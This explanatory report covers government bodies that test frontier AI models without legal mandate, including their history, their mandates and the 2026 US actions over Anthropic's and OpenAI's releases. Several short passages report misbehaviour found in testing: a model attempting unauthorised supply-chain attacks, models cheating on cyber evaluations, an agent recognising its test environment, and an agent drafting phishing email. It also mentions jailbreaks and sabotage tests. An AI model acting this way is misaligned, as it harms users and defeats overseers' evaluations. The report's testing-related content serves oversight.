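# Government bodies that test frontier AI models where the law does not require testing

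## What these bodies are and how they began

Since 2023, several governments have set up public organisations that test the most capable AI models. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and a US centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their staff examine models for dangerous abilities, try to break their safeguards, and watch how the models behave when left to work alone. No law requires developers to take part. The testers either get access by agreement with the company or work on models that are already public. Official names vary by country and change often, so *testing body* is the general term used here.

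### Frontier models

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Training sets the model's parameters, a vast set of numbers. Anyone with those numbers and enough computing power can run the model.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Governments adopted the idea in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The declaration focuses on "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. It sets no threshold of size, cost or skill, so a model can stop being a frontier model once enough better ones appear.

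Some models are hard to classify as frontier or not. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with those of models that companies keep to themselves. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of the institute's publications. On a strict reading neither model was at the frontier, but the case for testing them is strong because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

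A narrow AI system, such as a model that predicts the properties of proteins, cannot write an essay, but it might help someone design a pathogen. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document of AISI, includes narrow AI in the institute's scope wherever the potential for harm is high, and acknowledges that the term "frontier AI" is contested. In October 2026, AISI published a study of whether developers can make open-weight protein models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. The removal worked, though further training by a user might undo its effect. In practice, testers choose which systems to examine by their potential for harm, and "frontier" is a convenient label for the systems where most of that potential lies.

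### What an evaluation is

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The UK Government said in the founding document that evaluations are not pass/fail tests and set no conditions for release. Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, repeated the point a year later in *Our First Year*, after the institute had tested 16 models. They wrote that the tests were not "government safety certificates" and that AISI never endorses the safety of a particular model.

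**Capability tests** measure what a model can do, especially skills that would help an attacker. Ilott and Leung described several methods. An automated benchmark gives a quick measure of a model's ability from its answers to hundreds of questions. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work through realistic scenarios with the model. In a human uplift study, which resembles a medical trial, researchers give novices or computer science students access to AI, set them a potentially harmful task, and measure whether the AI improves their performance. To test hacking, AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, mock computer networks for a model to attack. In early 2026 it tested seven models on two of them.

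A poor score on a capability test may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers failed to draw it out. In mid-2026 AISI showed that raising the limit on computing power for an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools) changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A result is therefore best read as a minimum measure of what the model can do under the test conditions.

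**Safeguard tests** measure how hard it is to get harmful help out of a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also add filters that screen questions and answers. Testers look for a *jailbreak*, an input that gets past these defences. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems. A working jailbreak proves that the defences have a hole, but testers who find none in the time they have may have missed one.

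**Behaviour tests** examine what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models. These attacks tamper with software that other people's systems depend on. Earlier that year, AISI had tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

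Tests of a model's behaviour are less reliable if the model can detect that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still worked out AISI's name, the identity of one of the human operators, and a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can do this may be able to tell a test from real work, and it could then behave differently in each.

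The kinds of test also overlap. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A high score may then come from a forbidden shortcut, so that it overstates the model's skill but also gives evidence about its conduct. Evaluators who look only at the final score will miss this, and AISI has put much work into tools for reading the record of what an agent did.

### Before release and after it

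A *pre-deployment* test takes place before the developer releases the model, so the developer can still respond to the findings by strengthening a safeguard, limiting who gets access, or delaying the release. However, the testers need the company's permission. In late 2024, the UK and US institutes jointly ran pre-deployment tests of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

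The model that a body tests may differ slightly from the one the developer releases. For a study published in November 2025, AISI examined a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a version saved before launch. If a developer trains the model further or changes the filters after such a snapshot, the results apply only partly to the released model.

After release, a tester needs only an account or, for an open-weight model, a download. The US centre assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026. Tests after release can also use evidence that can't be gathered in a laboratory, such as usage data and incident reports, and the UK planned from the start to study some effects on society this way. Timing matters most for open-weight models, because testers who find a problem after release can do little more than warn people.

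### From taskforce to institute

The first of these bodies grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the British government announced on 24 April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Foundation models are AI systems that learn from massive data sets and can then do many kinds of task; ChatGPT runs on one. The aims in the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* were largely economic, though they included safety from the beginning. Ministers wanted "sovereign" national capability and wide adoption of safe and reliable models, and they planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services. They based the taskforce on the successful COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce, and it was to report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

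By autumn, testing had become central to the group's work. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, recruited researchers to evaluate models. On 26 October Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that an AI Safety Institute would follow. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety, that competition gave them reasons to hurry, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework".

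The institute opened on 2 November, the second day of an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It took over the taskforce's research team and evaluations. The work on AI in public services and on national capability stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology so that the new body could concentrate on risk. In the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised tests of models, including open-source ones, before and after release.

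A smaller meeting on the summit's second day mattered more for testing than the declaration for which the summit is best known. Ten countries, the EU and ten companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. China and India, which had both joined the declaration, did not. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that the participants recognised the need to assess new models rigorously before and after deployment, and that the governments said they planned to invest in public capability to do it. Each was to act "depending on their circumstances" and within its own laws, and no participant took on a binding duty.

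### The reasons the UK gave

In the founding document, the UK Government gave two main reasons for doing the testing itself. First, any safety research developers did themselves had no common standard of quality or consistency, and outsiders could not verify the results. Second, only governments could run evaluations related to national security, because the testers would need "very sensitive knowledge".

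These reasons do not carry equal weight. The lack of a common standard is an argument for outside testing in general, which a university or a private auditor might also supply. The argument from national security does single out the state. Someone who knows in detail how a chemical weapon works can judge whether a model's answer would really help a person make one, and a government cannot share that knowledge freely. But the argument covers only part of what the institute set out to do. Its first programme had four areas:

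- abilities that malicious users could exploit, such as hacking or work on biological weapons;
- effects on society, including bias, loss of privacy and harm to democracy;
- the strength of safeguards and security;
- loss of control, where people can no longer effectively constrain a system.

Secret knowledge is essential for much of the first area but of little use in the second, which includes tests of bias and persuasion. The government's better argument for running those tests itself was its independence from commercial pressure.

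Sunak also doubted that Parliament could write sensible laws for a technology that the government did not yet fully understand, so he chose to build expertise first and not to "rush to regulate". His concern had some merit, since a law passed in 2023 could have locked in the wrong tests. But the government would be learning about the models through access that only the companies could grant. When the institute opened, the leading companies had promised the taskforce priority access to their models, and the government could say only that it would seek the same for the institute.

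### The United States and the countries that followed

At Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, the US announced its own AI Safety Institute, a day before the British one opened. NIST (2023) described it as part of the agency's response to President Biden's recent executive order on AI. The UK already had a research team working inside government, while NIST began by inviting companies, universities and other groups into a consortium to develop methods of measurement, which is how a standards agency usually works. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and exchange staff.

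Official sources disagree about when the American institute began. It was publicly announced in November 2023, but some sources give February 2024. The confusion may come from *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, the press release that named Elizabeth Kelly as first director, in which the U.S. Department of Commerce wrote both that the institute "was established" under NIST and that it "will be established" there.

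Other governments followed over the next two years. Japan founded its AI Safety Institute on 14 February 2024, according to the institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024*. In May 2024, as a second summit opened in Seoul, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced plans for an international network of such institutes. By November it had ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). The EU takes part through its AI Office, which also helps to apply binding law.

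India is not on that list, although its government announced an institute in January 2025. Australia joined the network before it had an institute. The Australian AI Safety Institute was operating by May 2026, when AISI signed an agreement with it.

The table lists the national bodies in order of founding. The entries for Singapore, Canada, South Korea and France follow the Japanese list of August 2025, except that Singapore's date is changed from May 2025, almost certainly a slip, to May 2024. A dash means that neither the Japanese list nor AISI's own updates identify the parent organisation.

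| Country | Founding date | Name | Parent organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 November 2023 (announced) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
| United Kingdom | 2 November 2023 | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Japan | 14 February 2024 | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
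| Singapore | May 2024 | Singapore AI Safety Institute (the Digital Trust Centre) | Nanyang Technological University |
| Canada | November 2024 | Canadian AI Safety Institute | — |
| South Korea | November 2024 | AI Safety Institute | — |
| France | February 2025 | Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) | — |
| Australia | at work by May 2026 | Australian AI Safety Institute | — |

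The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though some have yet to do so (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The centre complied and took its present name that autumn. CAISI remains the handier label, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still uses it in the title of the GLM-5.2 assessment.

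Not every organisation in the table tests frontier models in the way that AISI and CAISI do. The Japanese institute brings together 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations, with a secretariat inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). Its publications up to 2025 were mostly guides to planning evaluations, organising red-teaming and maintaining data quality. Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre, which supplies testing tools. Both are bodies of the same general kind, but most of the public evidence on testing frontier models comes from AISI and CAISI.

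## What "non-statutory" means, for the rules and for the body

Officials and commentators often call this kind of testing "non-statutory", meaning that it does not rest on an act of the legislature. The word may mean that no law requires developers to do what a government asks, such as giving testers access to a model before release, or that no law created the testing body or gave it powers. Either can be true without the other. A parliament could create an institute by law and still leave every developer free to refuse testing, or it could impose strict duties on developers without having a testing body.

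A *non-statutory regime* is a set of government expectations for AI developers that no statute makes binding. A body has a *statutory footing* when an act of the legislature creates it or sets its duties or powers.

The UK's testing regime and its testing body, AISI, are both non-statutory. A developer that refuses to give AISI access to a model breaks no law. AISI is part of a government department, so ministers can rename, redirect or close it without a vote in Parliament, and they renamed it this way in February 2025.

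The two gaps also have different remedies. If Parliament passed an act that only put AISI on a statutory footing, a future minister would find it harder to close the institute, but developers could still refuse it access to their models. A duty on developers to accept testing would solve the access problem, and the government could then give the work to any competent body.

### Soft law and regulation at the point of use

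Governments without binding rules for frontier developers still try to influence them. *Soft law* means guidelines, codes, declarations and standards that governments expect people to follow but no court will enforce as law. The Bletchley Declaration is an example. A *voluntary commitment* is a promise a company makes in its own name. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would treat as intolerable and to explain how they would stay below them.

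Soft law can still have legal effects. If a company advertises that it keeps a safety promise and then breaks it, a consumer regulator may treat the advertisement as deceptive. A government can also copy a voluntary code into a contract, and a company that signs the contract then has to follow the code.

Most countries with soft law for developers combine it with *regulation at the point of use*, in which existing regulators supervise how AI is used. For example, a medicines regulator checks a diagnostic tool built on a language model, and a financial regulator checks a bank's automated lending. The British government chose this approach in a March 2023 white paper, which gave existing regulators five principles to apply but no new powers.

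The approach works well where a use already has a regulator, but it suits frontier models badly. The same model may serve a hospital, a bank and a criminal, and no sector regulator covers the criminal's use. A hospital regulator can reject a product, but it can't make the developer retrain the underlying model. Testing bodies partly fill this gap because they examine the model itself, before anyone has decided what to use it for.

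Two of the main reasons governments chose soft law were speed and uncertainty. Britain went from announcing a taskforce to opening an institute in a little over six months. By contrast, the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the duties on general-purpose models did not take effect until August 2025. Sunak gave uncertainty as his reason for not rushing to regulate.

The remaining reason was fear of losing investment or falling behind other countries. Trump's officials and advisers spent 2025 arguing that regulation would give China an advantage, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Other governments have taken a similar approach. The New Delhi Declaration, issued at an AI summit in India in February 2026, stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", as the government technology news site MeriTalk reported. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the White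 House science adviser, said he favoured regulating sector by sector, the American version of regulation at the point of use.

Speed and uncertainty are arguments for waiting, and they weaken as a government learns more about the models. The argument from investment does not weaken over time, and each country can cite the others' restraint as a reason for its own.

### Where each country stands

The table applies both questions only to rules made for AI developers. It excludes general laws on privacy, fraud or product safety, though these also apply to AI companies.

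| Jurisdiction | Does a law bind frontier developers on safety? | Does a law create or empower the testing body? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No | No |
| Singapore | No | No |
| India | No | No |
| Canada | No | No |
| Australia | No | No |
| Japan | Only a duty to cooperate with government policy, with no penalty | No |
| South Korea | Yes, above a threshold of training computation | Yes, but enforcement belongs to a minister |
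| European Union | Yes | Yes, through the European Commission's powers |
| United States (federal) | No duty to accept testing, but export controls can restrict distribution | No |

Singapore relies on published frameworks. In its November 2025 guidelines, India's government concluded that existing laws could deal with most of the risks and that the country did not need a separate AI law for now.

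Canada and Australia both proposed binding AI rules but did not adopt them. The Canadian government put an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act before Parliament in 2022, but the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, two months after the Canadian institute opened. Australia's government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI in September 2024. It dropped them in its National AI Plan of December 2025, choosing instead to rely on existing laws and regulators, with a new institute to test models and advise where those laws fall short.

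**Japan** is a hard case for the first question because it has a statute that works as soft law. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, gives businesses a duty to cooperate with government measures on AI but contains no fine or other penalty. If a company causes harm, the government can investigate and then offer guidance or advice. The Japanese institute is more than a year older than the Act and does not get its authority from it.

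**South Korea** has gone further with its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems that pass a threshold of training computation must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and report the results to the science minister. The Act also provides for an AI safety institute, which gives the Korean body a basis in statute that AISI lacks. However, the minister, not the institute, has the power to investigate a company and order it to correct a violation. The maximum fine for ignoring such an order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

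The **EU AI Office** is the clearest contrast with AISI. It is part of the European Commission, which has sole power under the AI Act to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, require access to a model in order to evaluate it, and order a developer to restrict or recall it. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need approval before releasing a model in Europe, but the AI Office can act afterwards.

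In the **United States**, NIST has a basis in statute but CAISI does not. The Commerce Department set up the centre by administrative decision, so the department could rename it twice without Congress. Some states have passed their own laws, including California, which since January 2026 has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to submit to CAISI testing. Federal testing in the US is therefore, on paper, about as voluntary as it is in Britain, though events in 2026 called that description into question.

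### The June order and the action against Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the White House began to reconsider its opposition to regulation. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, floated a licensing scheme like the one the Food and Drug Administration runs for new medicines. The industry and others in the White House resisted the idea, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

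President Trump chose something milder. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June, he gave several departments 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" for *covered frontier models*. These are models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold that the National Security Agency (NSA) sets with classified tests. Under the framework a developer could do three things:

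- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early.

The 30 days are a maximum, not a waiting period, and they come before the release to trusted partners. The public release comes later, so the whole process could take longer than a month.

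Trump added that nothing in this section of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model. Officials cannot cite the section as their authority for a licensing scheme, but they keep any powers they have under other laws, which a later section of the order explicitly preserves.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that review windows and a tier of trusted partners could become requirements in practice. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments and can be challenged in court.

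Four days after Heath's article, the Commerce Department used a power that did not come from the order. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI and private testers tried to break those safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and that none found a universal jailbreak. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

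Officials then learned of a possible jailbreak. On the morning of Friday 12 June they tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed. The two sides describe the request differently. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Fortune (2026) reported that senior officials described the legal order that followed as a last resort. But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat. In both versions, which appear in Fortune and in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an informal request came before the legal order.

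At about half past five, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordering it to get a licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any country or letting any foreign national use them, even inside the United States. He cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company decided it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

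It is unclear whether the law allowed this. Export-control specialists told Reuters that the department had never used this power, and that the regulations do not cover remote access, which is how people normally use these models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department quite often tells a company by private letter that it needs a licence, usually for sales of chips to particular customers in China. Applying such a requirement to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

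Anthropic also disputed the facts. It said that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, that the flaws Anthropic had seen were minor, and that other public models could find them too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Lutnick said he worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. Nobody outside the government can properly assess that risk, because the department published neither its own letter nor its evidence.

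The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company failed to do so. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic also said it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release. Such access had been voluntary before June, but cooperation on future models was now part of a settlement that the government could enforce by reimposing the controls.

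### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under restriction, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies instead of the public. The government had approved each company's participation, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI used milder language, writing that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It confirmed that it was limiting the launch at the government's request, and added that such a process should not become the long-term default. But chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the administration would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

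OpenAI acted on a request, two weeks after its closest competitor had refused one and lost its best product as a result. None of this was based on a legal order or on the voluntary framework, which officials had until the start of August to design.

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an unnamed source said on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, which followed two days later. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

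### The case that this is licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has made the fullest argument that the American system is voluntary in name only. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he accepts that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do, because the government decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. He also argues that companies thinking of resisting can see what happened to Anthropic.

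Conner thinks secrecy makes this worse. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Without public rules, he argues, a president could hold back one company's model and allow a rival's, or give a political party's staff early access as "trusted partners", and nobody would know. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters a good deal to AISI, given the hold on British access in September 2026.

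The White House's reply is legally correct, because no statute requires a developer to get permission, and neither does the June order. But the reply barely answers Conner's argument, which is about what happens to companies that decline.

Conner also overreaches in places. He calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the June order, but the order only denied that its own section authorised licensing, and Lutnick was acting under a 2018 law. The evidence of coercion also comes largely from one company, which was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes. If they were connected, other developers may have less to fear than Conner thinks.

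"Discretionary control" is also probably a better name than "licensing" for the American arrangement in the summer of 2026. A normal licensing system has published criteria, an application procedure and usually a right of appeal, and it applies to every company in the same position. The American arrangement had none of these features. A company could not know in advance what would satisfy the government, and weeks of testing with federal officials gave Anthropic no protection three days after launch. For a developer, this may be worse than needing a licence.

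Anthropic and Conner both think the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic wrote on the day of the ban that the government should have this power under a transparent statutory process, and Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review. They object that officials used a strong power without an agreed procedure.

### The White House Accord

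The administration's next step was much softer. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that the companies accepted: controls on what models can do and how they behave, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee it all.

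None of the accord's four layers is a government test. A company could keep every promise in the accord by using a private auditor and never show a model to CAISI, which tests models under separate agreements with developers. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement, although the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves.

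The accord at first had no deadlines, but officials and the six companies agreed on some when they met on 3 December (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*; Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

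### What would happen to a developer that said no?

To judge how much choice a developer has, the useful questions are what would happen if it refused a particular request, who could impose that consequence, and under what law. The regime's label is a poor guide. The questions have to be about a specific request because a government may tolerate one refusal and punish another.

In Britain, a developer that refused to let AISI test a model before release would face no legal penalty, though it might lose some goodwill and some useful findings about the model. In Japan, the government could offer the developer advice. In South Korea, a company that ignored its safety duties and then a corrective order could face a fine smaller than what many AI engineers earn in a month. The Korean rule is binding, unlike the British arrangement, but a fine that small would make little difference to a large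 American developer.

In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. It could refuse without a penalty because the code is only one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties still applied to Meta, and it could face a fine in the billions if it refused the Commission access to a model under the Act.

In the United States, whether compliance is voluntary in practice depends on the request. Anthropic cooperated with testing before the launch of Fable but refused a later request to withdraw the model. The government responded with a binding order within hours, so that request was not voluntary in any useful sense. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused, though it had good reason to expect unpleasant consequences.

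There is no public example of a developer that refused to give the US government early access to a model and then suffered for it. Anthropic is a special case because Lutnick has told it that the controls may return if it stops cooperating. For the other developers, early access may still be voluntary in the ordinary sense, but they have to judge that without having seen how the government would respond to a refusal.

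The accord has no stated penalty for companies that miss a deadline or never signed. Microsoft, which is also developing frontier models, is not one of the six signatories. A signatory without an auditor on 1 January 2027 will have broken a public promise to the president, and his administration will still have the export-control power it used in June.

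## What governments ask the bodies to do

A testing body's *mandate* is the set of tasks its government has given it and any limits on them. Where no statute exists, the mandate usually appears in a policy paper, a press release or a few lines on a website. In these texts, officials tend to describe the testing in some detail but write much less about what should happen if a model does badly.

### Testers, regulators, auditors and certifiers

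Several kinds of organisation check AI systems or write rules for them. They differ in what they may decide and who must obey them.

| Organisation | What it may decide | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|
| Testing body (AISI, CAISI) | Which models to ask for, how to test them, what to report | Nobody |
| Regulator (a medicines regulator; the European Commission under the AI Act) | Whether a company has broken a rule, and what it must do about it | Every company the law covers, usually with a right of appeal |
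| Auditor | Whether a company has met a stated set of criteria | Nobody, though investors or a regulator may act on the opinion |
| Certifier | Whether a product meets a standard and so gets a certificate | Nobody, unless a law or a buyer demands the certificate |
| Standards organisation (NIST) | What a standard contains | Nobody, until a law or a contract requires the standard |
| Private evaluator (METR) | Which work to take on and what to conclude | Nobody |

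An organisation can have influence even if nobody has to obey it. For example, if hospitals buy only certified scanners, a manufacturer that loses its certificate can no longer sell to them.

Testers, unlike auditors and certifiers, can work without criteria to judge against. AISI can report how many steps of a mock attack a model completed, even if nobody has decided how many steps are too many. Six American companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, a month before the companies' minimum internal standards are due.

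*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute wrote before it changed its name, describes early work on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that should trigger some action. Staff hoped eventually to define in advance which test results would count as crossing a threshold. That would make the institute's work more like an audit, though somebody else would have to enforce the result.

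METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, does similar work to AISI. For the Bletchley summit, the two organisations presented a test in which METR told an agent to steal a student volunteer's login details. The agent researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but failed to set up an account to send it from (AI Safety Institute, 2024). AISI can use secret government information, while METR has the advantage that ministers cannot redirect its work.

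Some organisations combine testing with other roles. NIST writes standards and houses CAISI. The EU AI Office evaluates models and helps enforce the law, so developers have to treat a bad test result as possible evidence against them. The UK Government kept testing separate from regulation when it founded AISI, writing that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". A few months later, AISI described itself as "a secondary check" on models whose developers remained responsible for them.

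### The usual tasks

The British government gave AISI three functions at the start: testing advanced AI, doing basic research on AI safety, and helping information move between companies, governments and the public. Officials included the last function partly because competition law and trade secrets limit what rival developers can tell each other, and they thought the institute could act as a trusted intermediary. The government also asked it to supply evidence to ministers and to house the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

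CAISI's mandate is a list of six tasks, which NIST publishes on the centre's web page:

- help to write guidelines and voluntary standards for security;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security;
- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries;
- look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- coordinate testing methods with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
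- represent American interests abroad.

The list comes after a general instruction to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research. The task of representing American interests is surprising for a technical centre because it includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is trade diplomacy. There is no similar task in the founding document of AISI, the British institute.

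Much of CAISI's output is guidance. Recent items listed by NIST include a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task, guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and an agreement to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI.

Most of the other governments gave their bodies fewer tasks. The table lists the main tasks in each mandate, and a body may do a little work on tasks not listed in its row.

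| Country | Does it test models? | Other main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, before and after release | Safety research, support for outside researchers, advice to government, sharing information |
| United States | Yes, mainly for risks to national security | Guidance and voluntary standards, contact with industry, comparison with foreign systems |
| Japan | Mostly develops methods for others to use | Guides, standards, coordination between ministries |
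| Singapore | Mostly develops methods and tools | Research on safer model design and on checking AI-generated content, policy advice |
| Canada | Mainly as part of research projects | Funding for academics, research directed by the government |
| South Korea | Yes | Safety research, policy work, international cooperation |
| India | Mostly develops tools, through universities and other partners | Research on problems such as bias and deepfakes |
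| Australia | Yes | Advice to ministers and regulators on risks and gaps in the law |

None of these eight bodies has the authority to approve or block a model's release. The EU AI Office comes closest, because the Commission can order a recall after release.

Approval would require legal authority and an agreed standard of acceptable risk, and in most countries neither existed when the bodies opened. AISI's staff also wrote in *Early lessons* that evaluation was "too nascent" to give confident assurance that a system was safe. Politics is probably a reason too, since ministers who approve a model would have to answer for it if it later caused harm.

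### How a mandate changes without a vote

The British government set out AISI's mandate in a command paper, a document that ministers present to Parliament on their own authority. The paper gave the institute a "headline mission" to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and allowed it to adjust its activities within that mission.

The mission has also changed since then. By the time of *Early lessons*, it was to give governments an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier systems. The AI Security Institute now says its mission is to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by ...", and that it also develops and tests mitigations. Developing mitigations goes well beyond measuring risk, because it means helping to make AI safer. Parliament did not vote on any of these versions of the mission.

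In the United States, the president can change CAISI's work by executive order, and the commerce secretary by direct instruction. Such changes also affect CAISI's agreements with companies. NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and explained that it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect the secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan.

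This flexibility is useful because the important risks can change within months. It also lets a minister drop a line of work without explaining the decision to anyone who could stop it.

### Britain changes "safety" to "security"

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Earlier that week, Britain and the United States had declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI at a summit in Paris. He explained the change to MPs in a written statement on 24 February, which the UK Parliament published as *AI Security Institute* (2025).

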